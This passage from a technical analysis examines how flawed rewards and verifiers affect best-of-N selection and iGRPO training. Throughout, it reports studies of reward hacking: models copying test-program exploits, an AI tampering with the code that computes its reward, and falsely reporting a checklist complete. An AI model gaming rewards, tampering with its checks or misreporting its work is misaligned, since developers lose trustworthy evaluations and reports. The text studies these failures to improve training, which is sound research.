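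Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, in the context of business decisions. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and each has an unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. The expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. When they are 1 apart, it is 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, it is 0.07, and the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. (These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.) The overstatement is therefore largest when the drafts are about equally good, which is also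 when the choice between them matters least.

The same effect occurs in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, and economists call it the winner's curse. AI safety researchers often call it regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *New paper* (2018), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes it as selecting "for the difference between the proxy and the goal" as well as for the goal.

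The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, using the fraction above. This corrects the winner's score, but if every draft's score shrinks by the same fraction, the same draft still wins. Scoring the winner again with fresh, independent errors also corrects its score without changing which draft was selected. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) makes this point about choosing treatments from data, where a held-out test set removes the optimistic bias from the evaluation but can't turn an ineffective choice into a good one. iGRPO doesn't use the winning draft's score after selection, so the overstatement matters less there than in self-improvement loops that keep a change because of its score.

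### Errors that change the winner

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still selects the same draft. GRPO's advantages don't change either. An error affects selection only if it changes which draft scores highest, and how soon that happens depends on how often the model writes the drafts it favors.

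Wahi illustrates this with a model that has only five possible answers. In one version, the reward has a rare flaw: its two highest scores go to poor answers that the model gives 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. In the other, the flaw is common: the highest score goes to a worthless answer that the model gives half the time. Working out best-of-N from these numbers gives:

| Drafts N | Rare flaw: average score | Rare flaw: true value | Common flaw: true value |
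|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.00 |

With the rare flaw, the true value rises until N = 8 and then falls towards 0.10 while the score keeps rising. With the common flaw, four drafts are enough to ruin the result. A method that picks the best of four, as iGRPO does, therefore faces little risk from exploits that the model rarely produces, at least before training makes them more common, but it has no such protection against frequent ones.

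### How far selection moves the model's answers

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by KL divergence, the quantity in GRPO's KL penalty. Here it measures how far the distribution of winning answers is from the distribution of single answers. Many papers give it as

log N − (N−1)/N

with natural logarithms, which comes to 0.64 for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.17 for N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, where the reward prefers 1. However large N becomes, the most that selection can do is return 1 every time, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. The formula is close to exact when each possible answer is so unlikely that the model almost never writes the same one twice.

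Long maths solutions meet that condition, but the formula also assumes that no two answers tie, and a two-valued reward breaks that assumption. Selection with such a reward only moves probability from rejected answers to accepted ones. If the verifier accepts a share s of single drafts, the divergence can't exceed −log s. This limit is 0.48 for the easier question above and 2.67 for the hard one.

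Wahi uses a standard inequality to show that selection can widen the gap between score and true value by at most M√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence and M is the difference between the reward's largest and smallest errors. For the accept-or-reject verifier, M is 1, so the limit for N = 4 is 0.56. On the hard question, the gap grows by 0.13, well below the limit.

Distance from the base model is also a poor guide to which of two methods is more at risk. In another of Wahi's examples, the base model gives one wrongly rewarded answer a third of the time. One change to the model has a divergence of 0.280 from the base and reduces that answer's probability to 15%. Another has a divergence of only 0.013 but raises the probability to 40%.

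### When more drafts make the result worse

In the normal-error example, the winner's true value never stops rising, but this depends on how often very large errors occur. An extremely high score could come from a very good draft or a very large error. Normal errors become rare so quickly as they get larger that a higher score is always evidence of a better draft. If very large errors are more common than that, an extremely high score may be almost no evidence of quality.

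*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law and have heavier tails than the true values, score and true value can be negatively correlated among the top scorers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) simulates best-of-N with N up to 65,536. With normally distributed errors, the true value kept rising as N increased. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, it never rose significantly above its starting level.

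Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, made this more precise. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at quantile u of the score distribution, so that Q(0.99) belongs to answers that outscore 99% of the others. The true value of best-of-N is then

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du

The factor N·u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's quantile, which tends towards 1 as N grows. The winner comes from the top 1% of the distribution 4% of the time at N = 4, 15% at N = 16 and 47% at N = 64. A flaw confined to the top 1% therefore hardly affects the best of four drafts but can dominate the best of 64. Gui and colleagues also prove that V(N) can fall only if Q falls somewhere.

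For independent errors and a true value with an upper limit, they distinguish three cases as N grows:

- With normal errors, the winner's true value approaches the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off below the maximum.
- With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average of a random draft.

If the reward is noisiest on bad drafts, an extreme score probably comes from a bad draft, and the top-scoring draft can be worse than one picked at random, even when the errors are normally distributed. In one simulation where best-of-N failed, the reward's rank accuracy was still 0.828, so decent average accuracy doesn't rule this out.

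Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use the term "inference-time reward hacking" for cases where stronger selection keeps raising the score but, past some threshold, lowers the true reward. As selection gets stronger, the true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. By their main theorem, these are the only possible curves for best-of-N, whatever the true reward is.

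The accuracy of best-of-N can rise again after it falls. Suppose answers are wrong below the 60th percentile of scores, right from there to the 98th, wrong from the 98th to the 99.98th, and right above that. Best-of-N is then correct 38% of the time at N = 1, 84% at N = 8, 6% at N = 200 and 98% at N = 20,000. The safer claim is Gui and colleagues' result that V(N) has no more turning points than Q does. A developer who stops adding samples at the first decline will find the best N only if the curve has a single peak.

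In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and defined the true reward to equal the score, except among the top scorers, where it fell as the score rose. With this flaw in the top 5%, the true reward from ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew. A softer version, which picks answers at random with a preference for high scores, earned about 10% more true reward from about 50 samples onwards. Since they built the flaw in, the experiment can't show how common such flaws are. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, some of them on data with 25% of the labels wrong, and the true reward again rose and then fell. They could find the best N or degree of softness, but only with a sample of true rewards.

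Gui and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often real reward models fail in this way. They tested 13 reward models on five public sets of tasks covering maths, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was worse than average in six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation. One reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, did best with two samples and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by 32. For three others, any selection was worse than none, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points. One of these three was Nemotron-340B, so large reward models can also fail in this way.

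The results on maths were more reassuring. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem, and found no statistically supported decline in accuracy when the models saw both question and answer. When the models saw only the answers, accuracy with one of them, Tulu-3 8B, peaked at N = 4 and was 6 points lower at N = 256. The decline disappeared when they hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. Accuracy could still decline at larger N, and the model that wrote the answers was never trained on these rewards.

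A developer with some labelled answers can check for this problem in advance by testing whether the top-scoring eighth is worse than average. Applied to one half of the data, this check predicted very well where limiting N would help in the other half (an AUC of 0.983, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 0.972. Limiting N gained an average of 9.2 points in the six bad cases and 0.85 points over all 65.

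A reward that selects well on one kind of task can also do badly on another. Iyengar tested Weaver, a score that combines many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, choosing the top-scoring answer gave 86–93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single judge call per answer.

### Selection, weights and prompts

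Wahi also compares selection with changing the model's weights and changing its prompt, two other ways of optimising against a flawed reward. In the five-answer model, a flexible reweighting of the answers stands in for training, and a more restricted one stands in for prompting. With the rare flaw, simulated training reached a true value of 0.666, then fell to 0.398 as optimisation pressure increased. Simulated prompting couldn't concentrate on the rare bad answers and ended at 0.603. With the common flaw, simulated prompting ended at 0.042, so its limited flexibility helped only when the exploit was hard to reach.

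iGRPO combines all three. The evidence on prompts is thinner than on selection, but Wahi reports one case from a production system that searched automatically for better instructions. One change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task, did not change.

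## What changes when the selected draft enters the prompt

Because the verifier scores iGRPO's refinements afresh, a random mistake in the draft's score does little harm. The model reads a worse draft, but the mistake doesn't push training in the wrong direction. The larger risk is that refinements can copy the draft's right answer, which earns reward even under a perfect verifier, or copy an exploit that helped the draft get selected.

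### Random errors

With the draft in place, the update is ordinary policy-gradient training on a longer question. For a fixed augmented prompt q′, Hatamizadeh and colleagues derive the gradient as

E[ (R(o) − b(q′)) · ∇ log π(o | q′) ]

where o is a refinement, R(o) is its reward and b(q′) is a baseline that doesn't depend on o. The draft's score doesn't appear in it.

Random errors in the refinements' own scores also average out. Let p(q′) be the chance that a refinement is correct, and suppose the verifier accepts any wrong refinement with probability a and rejects any correct one with probability r. The chance that it accepts a refinement is then

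a + (1 − a − r) · p(q′)

so the gradient is (1 − a − r) times what a perfect verifier would give. With a = 0.05 and r = 0.10, the average update is 15% smaller and points the same way. (With a two-valued reward, GRPO's group mean and standard deviation change the size of the average step on a given prompt but not its direction. Dividing by answer length can change the direction, but plain GRPO has that problem too.)

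Rejection-sampling fine-tuning has no such protection, because the selected answer is the training target. On the earlier hard question, where the verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers, 71% of the accepted answers are wrong, and fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of them. In iGRPO, the same wrong answer would only go into the prompt. The verifier would then score each refinement, accepting 5% of those that repeated the mistake and all of the correct ones.

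This argument holds only if the verifier's errors vary from one scoring to the next, which isn't true of most rule-based verifiers. If a refinement copies the draft's final answer, an answer-matching program will return the same verdict. So if a draft passes because the reference answer is wrong, every copy of it passes too. Errors that look random across a training set can therefore act as small systematic flaws once drafts enter the prompt. A judge that samples its verdicts is closer to the ideal case, though Iyengar found in tests that many judge errors also repeat.

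A worse draft might still make the trained model less accurate, but there is some evidence that the effect is small. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) trained Mathstral-7B on about 8,800 maths problems with a variant of GRPO. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, had written a draft for each problem in advance, and the prompt included this draft during training but not at test time. When every draft was a wrong attempt at the same problem, the trained model scored 70.36% on MATH-500, averaged over ten seeds. A model trained without drafts scored 70.82%, a difference well within the noise.

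### How selection leaks the answer

When the selected draft is correct, the model can earn the reward by copying its answer. Suppose the verifier is perfect, the model solves a question 30% of the time, and iGRPO picks the best of four drafts. The selected draft is correct with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A model that copies the draft's answer without checking it therefore earns 0.76 on average, compared with 0.30 for one that ignores the draft and attempts the question again.

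Selection alone creates this incentive. If the algorithm inserted one draft at random, copying would earn 0.30, exactly as much as solving the question again. In general, copying earns

1 − (1 − p)^N − p

more than a fresh attempt, where p is the chance of solving the question from scratch. This is zero for N = 1. For N = 4 it peaks at 0.47, when p is about 0.37. The verifier has access to the reference answer, and using it to choose the draft passes some of that information into the prompt. The model never sees the draft's score, but it can learn from experience that drafts in the prompt are usually right.

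Developers want the model to check the draft, keep it if it is right, and solve the question again if it is wrong. A model that did this perfectly would earn 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.83. Blind copying earns only 0.07 less, so the model can get most of the extra reward without learning to find mistakes.

Copying also uses up the training signal. The table assumes that the model copies blindly at some rate and otherwise solves the question from scratch:

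| How often the model copies | Average reward | Groups of four with mixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.30 | 75% |
| Half the time | 0.53 | 73% |
| 90% of the time | 0.71 | 22% |
| Always | 0.76 | 0% |

If all four refinements copy the same draft, they get the same score and provide no training signal for GRPO. This limits how strongly training can reinforce copying, but it also means that if a model always copies, that question can't train it to stop. Because the KL coefficient is zero, no other term in the objective discourages copying.

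### What happens when models train with correct drafts

Deng also ran the experiment with correct drafts, and the result was much worse. Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 57.2% during training and then fell to about 36%, below the untrained model's 54.2%. The answers shrank to near-copies of the draft, and their entropy collapsed. Deng calls this a "copying shortcut" because the model had learned to extract the visible answer, which was missing at test time. The prompt had warned that the draft might contain errors and asked the model to write its own solution, much as iGRPO's prompt does, so such an instruction isn't enough to prevent copying.

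iGRPO raised accuracy instead. The likeliest reason is that some of its drafts are wrong. In Deng's experiment every draft was correct, so copying never failed. In the example above, 24% of selected drafts are wrong, and copying one of them earns nothing. But wrong drafts become rarer as the policy improves, so iGRPO moves towards Deng's conditions as training goes on. Other differences may matter as well. Deng's drafts came from another model and stayed fixed throughout training, and the experiment covered one learner and one subject.

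Deng removed the incentive to copy by shuffling the drafts, so that each problem came with a wrong attempt at a different problem. This gave the best score, 71.98%. Correct drafts for different problems gave 69.02%. Deng can't fully explain why irrelevant wrong drafts help, but the shuffled results suggest that correct drafts for the same problem hurt mainly by revealing its answer.

Models also take answers from the prompt without being trained to. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) gives a model increasingly long portions of another model's reasoning and has it answer after each one. On AIME problems that the model that wrote the reasoning solved and the model reading it eventually answered correctly, the paper reports that 94.5% of the first correct answers came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. The partial reasoning before that point rarely helped. The pattern was weaker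 on logic puzzles, where the answer has many parts and the text reveals them gradually.

Training a model to answer and then revise often makes it copy its first answer more, even when no reward selects that answer. In *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the share of second answers that differed from the first fell sharply under plain two-turn training. SCoRe, an earlier two-stage training scheme, slowed the fall, and letting the model revise only when it judged its first answer wrong prevented it. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained only on single answers also tended to repeat themselves when asked to try again. It reports that one 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of distinct answers fell from 38.0% to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. A model may therefore already tend to copy before iGRPO starts.

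In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, copying the first answer made the second turn mostly useless but did not make first answers less accurate. After plain two-turn training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got 62.1% of its first answers right on MATH-500, compared with 61.6% after single-turn training. But their method trained on both first and second answers. iGRPO trains only on refinements, so if the model stops reasoning when it refines a draft, no other part of the update trains it to answer the question without one.

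Jiang and colleagues' own method also pays a bonus for improving on the first answer and charges a penalty for making it worse. This wouldn't help in iGRPO because all four refinements follow the same draft. Subtracting the draft's score would lower their rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean would then cancel that change.

### Whether the gains carry over to the bare question

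High reward with a draft in the prompt is only useful if the model also gets better without one. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for hints, which a second model writes when all of the first model's answers to a question have failed. They define the hint reliance of an answer as

ρ = log π(answer | question + hint) − log π(answer | question)

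and average it over the correct answers. If the model succeeds with probability p_h when it sees the hint and p when it doesn't, they prove that

p ≥ p_h · e^(−ρ)

With p_h = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, the success rate on the bare question must be at least 0.49. With ρ = 3, the minimum drops to 0.04. A word-for-word copy of a long draft is nearly certain when the draft is in the prompt and almost impossible without it, so its reliance is very large and the bound guarantees nothing.

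When Xia and colleagues rewarded hints only for producing groups with mixed scores, reliance on the hints rose steadily during training. When they also penalised reliance, it stayed low and accuracy without hints was higher. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.2% with the penalty, 42.7% without it and 41.1% with plain GRPO. Some reliance on the prompt therefore reduces the benefit without eliminating it, which fits iGRPO's modest gains. Their system rejects hints that give away the final answer, so these results don't cover that worst case. Reliance would be easy to measure for iGRPO's refinements by computing each one's probability with and without the draft.

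*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses hints, with the reward unchanged, to get correct answers to questions that the model otherwise always fails. A selected draft can't supply a correct answer to these questions, because it is correct only if at least one of the drafts was correct. In that case, GRPO would usually have had a mix of correct and incorrect answers to learn from anyway.

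Text written with the answer in view is much more dangerous when a model is trained to produce it from the question alone. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to 935 maths problems. For one set, the prompt contained only the problem. For the other, it also included the correct answer and a request for reasoning that reached it. They kept only solutions with the right final answer and fine-tuned the same model on each set. Training on the solutions written with the answer in view gave 78.9% on MATH-500 and 44.4% on AIME, compared with 95.1% and 71.7% for the other set. Checking final answers could not have caught this, because every solution in both sets had the right one.

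The damage came mainly from solutions that justified a known answer instead of deriving it. When Lee and colleagues kept the answer visible but replaced the request with a neutral instruction, the drop on MATH-500 shrank from 16.2 points to about one. This is mildly reassuring for iGRPO, which prompts the model to improve the solution rather than justify the draft's answer. iGRPO also keeps the draft in the prompt when it computes the update, so the model learns what to write when given a draft. A developer who saved iGRPO's refinements and later fine-tuned on them without the drafts would lose that protection and come much closer to Lee and colleagues' experiment.

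### A flaw that earns reward twice

So far the verifier has been perfect or has made isolated errors. If it has a systematic flaw, a draft can be selected because it exploits that flaw, and a refinement that copies the exploit earns reward for the same reason.

In this invented example, a draft on a hard question is an honest success 2% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. The verifier accepts both and rejects everything else, so honest successes outnumber exploits 2 to 1 in plain GRPO. With four drafts, the selected draft is an honest success 7.6% of the time, an exploit 3.8% of the time, and a failure otherwise. Selection makes both more common, but the ratio is still 2 to 1.

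The ratio can change in the next step. Suppose the model copies an honest solution half the time and an exploit 90% of the time, and otherwise answers as if it had seen no draft. Honest successes then make up 5.7% of refinements and exploits 4.4%, a ratio of 1.3. Other copying rates give other results:

| Copying rate, honest / exploit | Honest refinements | Exploit refinements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
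| No draft in the prompt | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% / 90% | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| 90% / 90% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.0 |
| 90% / 50% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 3.1 |

Reusing the reward therefore favours whichever kind of accepted answer, exploit or honest solution, the model copies more readily. That may be exploits, because a trick is often short and works on many questions, while a long derivation leaves more room for error. If the model copies honest solutions more readily, drafts raise the ratio of honest solutions to exploits. But in all three cases with drafts, exploits are at least 2.8 times as common as without them, so the model has more chances to learn them.

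An exploit in the prompt can also cause training to penalize honest attempts. If three refinements in a group copy the exploit and pass while the fourth makes an honest attempt and fails, the honest attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. If all four copy the exploit, they get the same score and the model learns nothing from that group. At a copying rate of 90%, all four copy it in about two-thirds of the groups with an exploit in the prompt.

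If an independent verifier without the flaw scored the refinements while the flawed one still picked the drafts, exploits would enter the prompt as often as before, but copies of them would get no reward. The copies would rarely get a negative advantage either, because that requires an honest success in the same group. With these numbers, fewer than 1% of the groups with an exploit in the prompt would contain an honest success.

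Using the better verifier to pick the drafts would also help, even if the flawed one still scored the refinements. With copying rates of 50% and 90%, the ratio would rise from 1.3 to 3.2. It would reach 6.0 if the algorithm also left the draft out of the prompt whenever all four failed, because otherwise an exploit could be selected from the tied failures. These gains depend on the two verifiers having different flaws, since switching to a verifier that also accepts the exploit would change nothing.

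### How readily models copy exploits

The example depends on copying rates. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) measured something close to them in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained coding models with GRPO against a test program with known loopholes until the models exploited it. They then showed the accepted programs to 14 other models as references for new tasks. To count as an exploit, a new program had to use a known loophole, pass the flawed test and fail a stricter test used only for measurement.

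With ten references, models adopted the exploit at rates from 0% to 84.9%. Most open-weight models stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, but when the references contained a different exploit, its rate was only 18.6%. Hu and colleagues say the gap arose because the first exploit looked like ordinary reusable code, while the second looked unrelated to the task. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1% with both, although it was surely capable of copying them. However, when models could revise after failing the test, GPT-5.5 adopted the first exploit in 24.9% of the cases where its initial attempt had failed. It is therefore unsafe to assume a single copying rate, even for one model.

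Hu and colleagues also derive when exploits spread from one round of copying to the next. If a model sees k accepted programs as references, their growth factor is

R = k·θ / u

where θ is the chance that the model adopts the exploit when one of the references contains it, and u is its honest success rate. When exploits are still rare, their share of accepted programs grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. With one reference and θ = 0.1, R is 0.2 for a task that the model solves half the time and 2 for a task that it solves 5% of the time. Honest successes dilute the exploits, and hard tasks have few of them. The experiments mostly fit this. Across all tasks, honest programs generally diluted the exploits, but on hard tasks the exploits persisted in several chains of models, and in some they grew more common. In one such set of chains, the copied code also acquired more persuasive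 comments justifying the exploit.

When a model combined programs from several other models, exploits almost never survived if a program without an exploit had also passed the test. iGRPO shows the model only one draft, so the model cannot compare it with another.

Hu and colleagues' results also support using a separate grader. Fewer exploits got through when another model reviewed each program, and almost none did when several models reviewed it. But reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, and most accepted more exploits when they were shown that the program had passed the flawed test, so a second grader is less independent if it is given the first one's result.

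These copying rates come from models whose weights were never updated. The references also came from other tasks, whereas a draft in iGRPO addresses the same question. The rates make the second row of the table plausible for some models and exploits, but they don't show how training would affect the copying.

### Training on repeated attempts

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) is the closest training experiment. It tested whether a model learns more exploits when its training data comes from repeated attempts in one context. The experiment used gpt-4o-mini and a series of five tasks from earlier work by Denison and colleagues. The tasks ranged from flattering the user, through falsely reporting that a checklist was complete, to tampering with the code that computes the reward. The model trained on the first four tasks and was only tested on the fifth.

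One experiment compared two ways of collecting data for expert iteration. In the standard version, the model made one attempt at each prompt. In the other, it made up to five attempts in a row, and after each failure it saw its reward and reflected on how to do better. Both versions had the same budget of output tokens, and both trained the model on its successful attempts before moving it to the next task. At test time, the model got a single attempt with no history in the prompt.

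After training on repeated attempts, the model tampered with its reward in two of three runs, though very rarely, and it never did so in the standard version. Even without training, the model found exploits through repeated attempts that it missed in single ones. On one of the checklist tasks, the original gpt-4o-mini never cheated in 10,240 single attempts, but cheated in 2% of the sequences in which it could reflect and try again.

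The comparison rests on only three of the six runs, one standard and two with repeated attempts, because the others ended early. McKee-Reid and colleagues stopped a run if it produced fewer than ten successful examples for a task. Two standard runs stopped after the second task, and one run with repeated attempts stopped after producing five examples for the third. The complete standard run trained on 342 examples of cheating on the fourth task, more than either of the other complete runs (78 and 144), but never tampered with its reward. This suggests that the amount of exploit data isn't the whole explanation, though a single run isn't enough to establish that.

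The setting also differs from iGRPO. The context contained failed attempts with their rewards instead of a winning draft, and the successful attempt became the training target, as in rejection sampling. Only cheating earned a reward in these tasks, so honest solutions couldn't compete with exploits, and the ratio in the example above would have been zero from the start. The study covered one small model, and the paper cautions against drawing conclusions about production training from it. The study shows that context can help a model find exploits, which training then carries over to prompts without that context. It doesn't test whether the same reward should both select drafts and score refinements.

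Later work has measured exploits in more realistic settings, though not with drafts in the prompt. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair exploited flawed tasks 32% to 170% more often, with the largest increase in coding.

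A higher exploit rate per draft reduces the protection that comes from sampling only a few drafts. If 1% of a model's drafts contain an exploit, the chance that at least one of four contains it is 3.9%. If the rate per draft rose by 170%, to 2.7%, that chance would rise to 10.4%.

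## What a faulty verifier costs in selection and in training

Random mistakes in a verifier do much more damage when it selects answers than when it trains a model. Systematic flaws can ruin training, but mainly when the model can learn to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts. Hou tested random mistakes by degrading one verifier and measuring the effect on both selection and training.

### One degraded verifier, two uses

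The original verifier is a program that compares a GSM8K answer with the reference. Hou degraded it in two ways. The noisy version reverses each verdict with probability ε. The format-only version ignores the answer and accepts any response with the required tags.

To test selection, Hou re-ranked answers that OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, had written before training, with 32 answers to each of 512 questions. To test training, Hou ran 80 steps of GRPO with the degraded verifiers as the reward, then used the original verifier to grade the trained models on 1,319 test questions.

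Selection and training start from different accuracies, so this section compares how much of a perfect verifier's gain each keeps when the verifier makes errors. In selection, a perfect verifier raises accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%. With 10% of verdicts reversed, accuracy rises to 53.1%, which keeps 57% of the gain. In training, a perfect verifier raises accuracy from 18.3% to 44.4%. With 10% of verdicts reversed, accuracy rose to 42.1% on one seed and 45.9% on the other, which are 91% and 106% of the gain.

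| Verifier | Best-of-32 accuracy | Gain kept by selection | Gain kept by training (two seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 77.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% | 57% | 91%, 106% |
| 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% | 14% | 61%, 83% |
| 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% | 0% | not run |
| Format only | 21.3% | 1% | 30%, 16% |

A technical failure interrupted the main test, so the training figures for 30% come from a different one, a comparison of the models on 1,024 held-out questions after 60 training steps. In that comparison, the 10% version kept 99% of the gain.

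At 30%, best-of-32 does much worse than majority voting, which reached 45.5%. A developer with a verifier this noisy would do better to ignore it when selecting drafts, but could still train with it.

The format-only verifier fails at selection because 94% of the untrained model's responses already have the right format, so it rejects almost nothing. It is also of little use in training, because at that rate only about 38% of groups of eight responses would contain a badly formatted one, and the model would learn nothing from the other groups.

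Training on format probably raised accuracy in part by making the model's sampling less random. On the validation questions, the untrained model scored 21% when it sampled its answers and 42% when it always picked the most likely next token, so almost any training that makes the model favor its most likely answers would raise the sampled score. This effect probably also explains part of the 26-point gain from the perfect verifier, since accuracy without sampling rose by only about 10 points. Training also lost less than selection in the 30% comparison, which doesn't use sampling.

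### Why random flips hurt selection more

Let η be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the verifier reverses its verdict with probability ε, the expected reward is

E[R | η] = (1−ε)·η + ε·(1−η) = (1−2ε)·η + ε

If a verifier misjudges each answer with probability ε = 0.1, a right answer receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8 but still favors right answers. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the constant ε but leaves the gap scaled by 1−2ε. More generally, if the verifier accepts wrong answers at rate a and rejects right ones at rate r, the factor is 1−a−r.

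Hou argues that GRPO's division by the standard deviation, together with the rescaling in the Adam optimiser, removes this factor exactly. That is too strong. The formula describes average rewards, but the actual rewards are still zeros and ones, and their standard deviation doesn't shrink by 1−2ε. Suppose a large group contains a share p of right answers, so that the verifier accepts a share q = ε + (1−2ε)p. The average difference in advantage between right and wrong answers is then

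(1−2ε) · √( p(1−p) / (q(1−q)) )

times what a perfect verifier would give. With p = 0.183, as in Hou's experiment, this comes to 0.72 for 10% flips and 0.32 for 30%. Normalisation therefore makes the loss slightly worse than 1−2ε on hard questions. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, which would restore the lost strength if the noise had shrunk by the same factor, but the noise hasn't shrunk.

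Averaging better explains why training lost so little. Each step used 256 answers, so 80 steps used 20,480 verdicts. A right answer passes nine times in ten and a wrong one once in ten, so over that many verdicts training clearly favors right answers. The learning curve may also have helped. In a longer run with the perfect verifier, one seed had nearly plateaued by step 80, and a run with a weaker signal has time to catch up with one that has stopped improving.

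Selection uses the verdicts on a question's answers only once, to pick one answer. Suppose two of 32 answers are right and the verifier misjudges each answer with 10% probability. On average it accepts 1.8 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and an answer picked at random from those accepted is right about 42% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the selected answer would always be right.

In Hou's noise, a hash of the response determines whether its verdict flips, so identical text always gets the same verdict, but any change of wording gets a new random draw. This matters for methods that put drafts in the prompt, because a refinement that copied a wrongly accepted draft but rephrased one sentence would usually be rejected, whereas an answer-matching program would usually accept it again.

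The experiment also covers only one small model, grade-school arithmetic, and flips that are equally likely in both directions. The perfect-verifier run has only one seed, which is why a noisy run can appear to keep 106% of the gain. Hou studied selection and training separately, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when selected answers are used in training.

### How much random noise training tolerates

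*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the general case using J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which equals 1−a−r. If J is positive, noise mostly slows learning. If J is zero or negative, more training fails to improve the model or makes it worse.

At equal J, false positives tend to hurt performance more than false negatives do. In Gupta and Joshi's code-generation experiments, the final score was 20.8 with a clean verifier. With J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

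The normalisation formula suggests one reason why false positives can do more harm than false negatives. If the verifier has a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate r, then 1−a−r replaces 1−2ε, and the verifier accepts a share q = a + (1−a−r)p of answers, where p is the share that are right. When 10% of answers are right, a verifier with a = 0.6 and r = 0.1 keeps 19% of the signal, and one with the two rates swapped keeps 27%. Most answers to a hard question are wrong, so a high false-positive rate affects more answers than an equally high false-negative rate and adds more noise. On easy questions, false negatives do more harm.

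How the errors cluster also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and corrupted the test results. In one version, they reversed the results for every answer in a group. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score in late training stayed within one percentage point of the clean run's, and at 30% it stayed within about two points. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Performance dropped substantially at 40%.

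Flipping the results of individual answers did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the final score was 0.863 with individual flips and 0.883 with whole-group flips, against 0.884 for the clean run. A whole-group flip reverses the sign of every advantage but leaves equal scores equal, but individual flips can give different scores to answers that should score the same. If all eight answers in a group are right, a verifier with 10% individual flips wrongly rejects at least one 57% of the time. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65. These false advantages cancel on average, but they add noise and become more common as the model improves.

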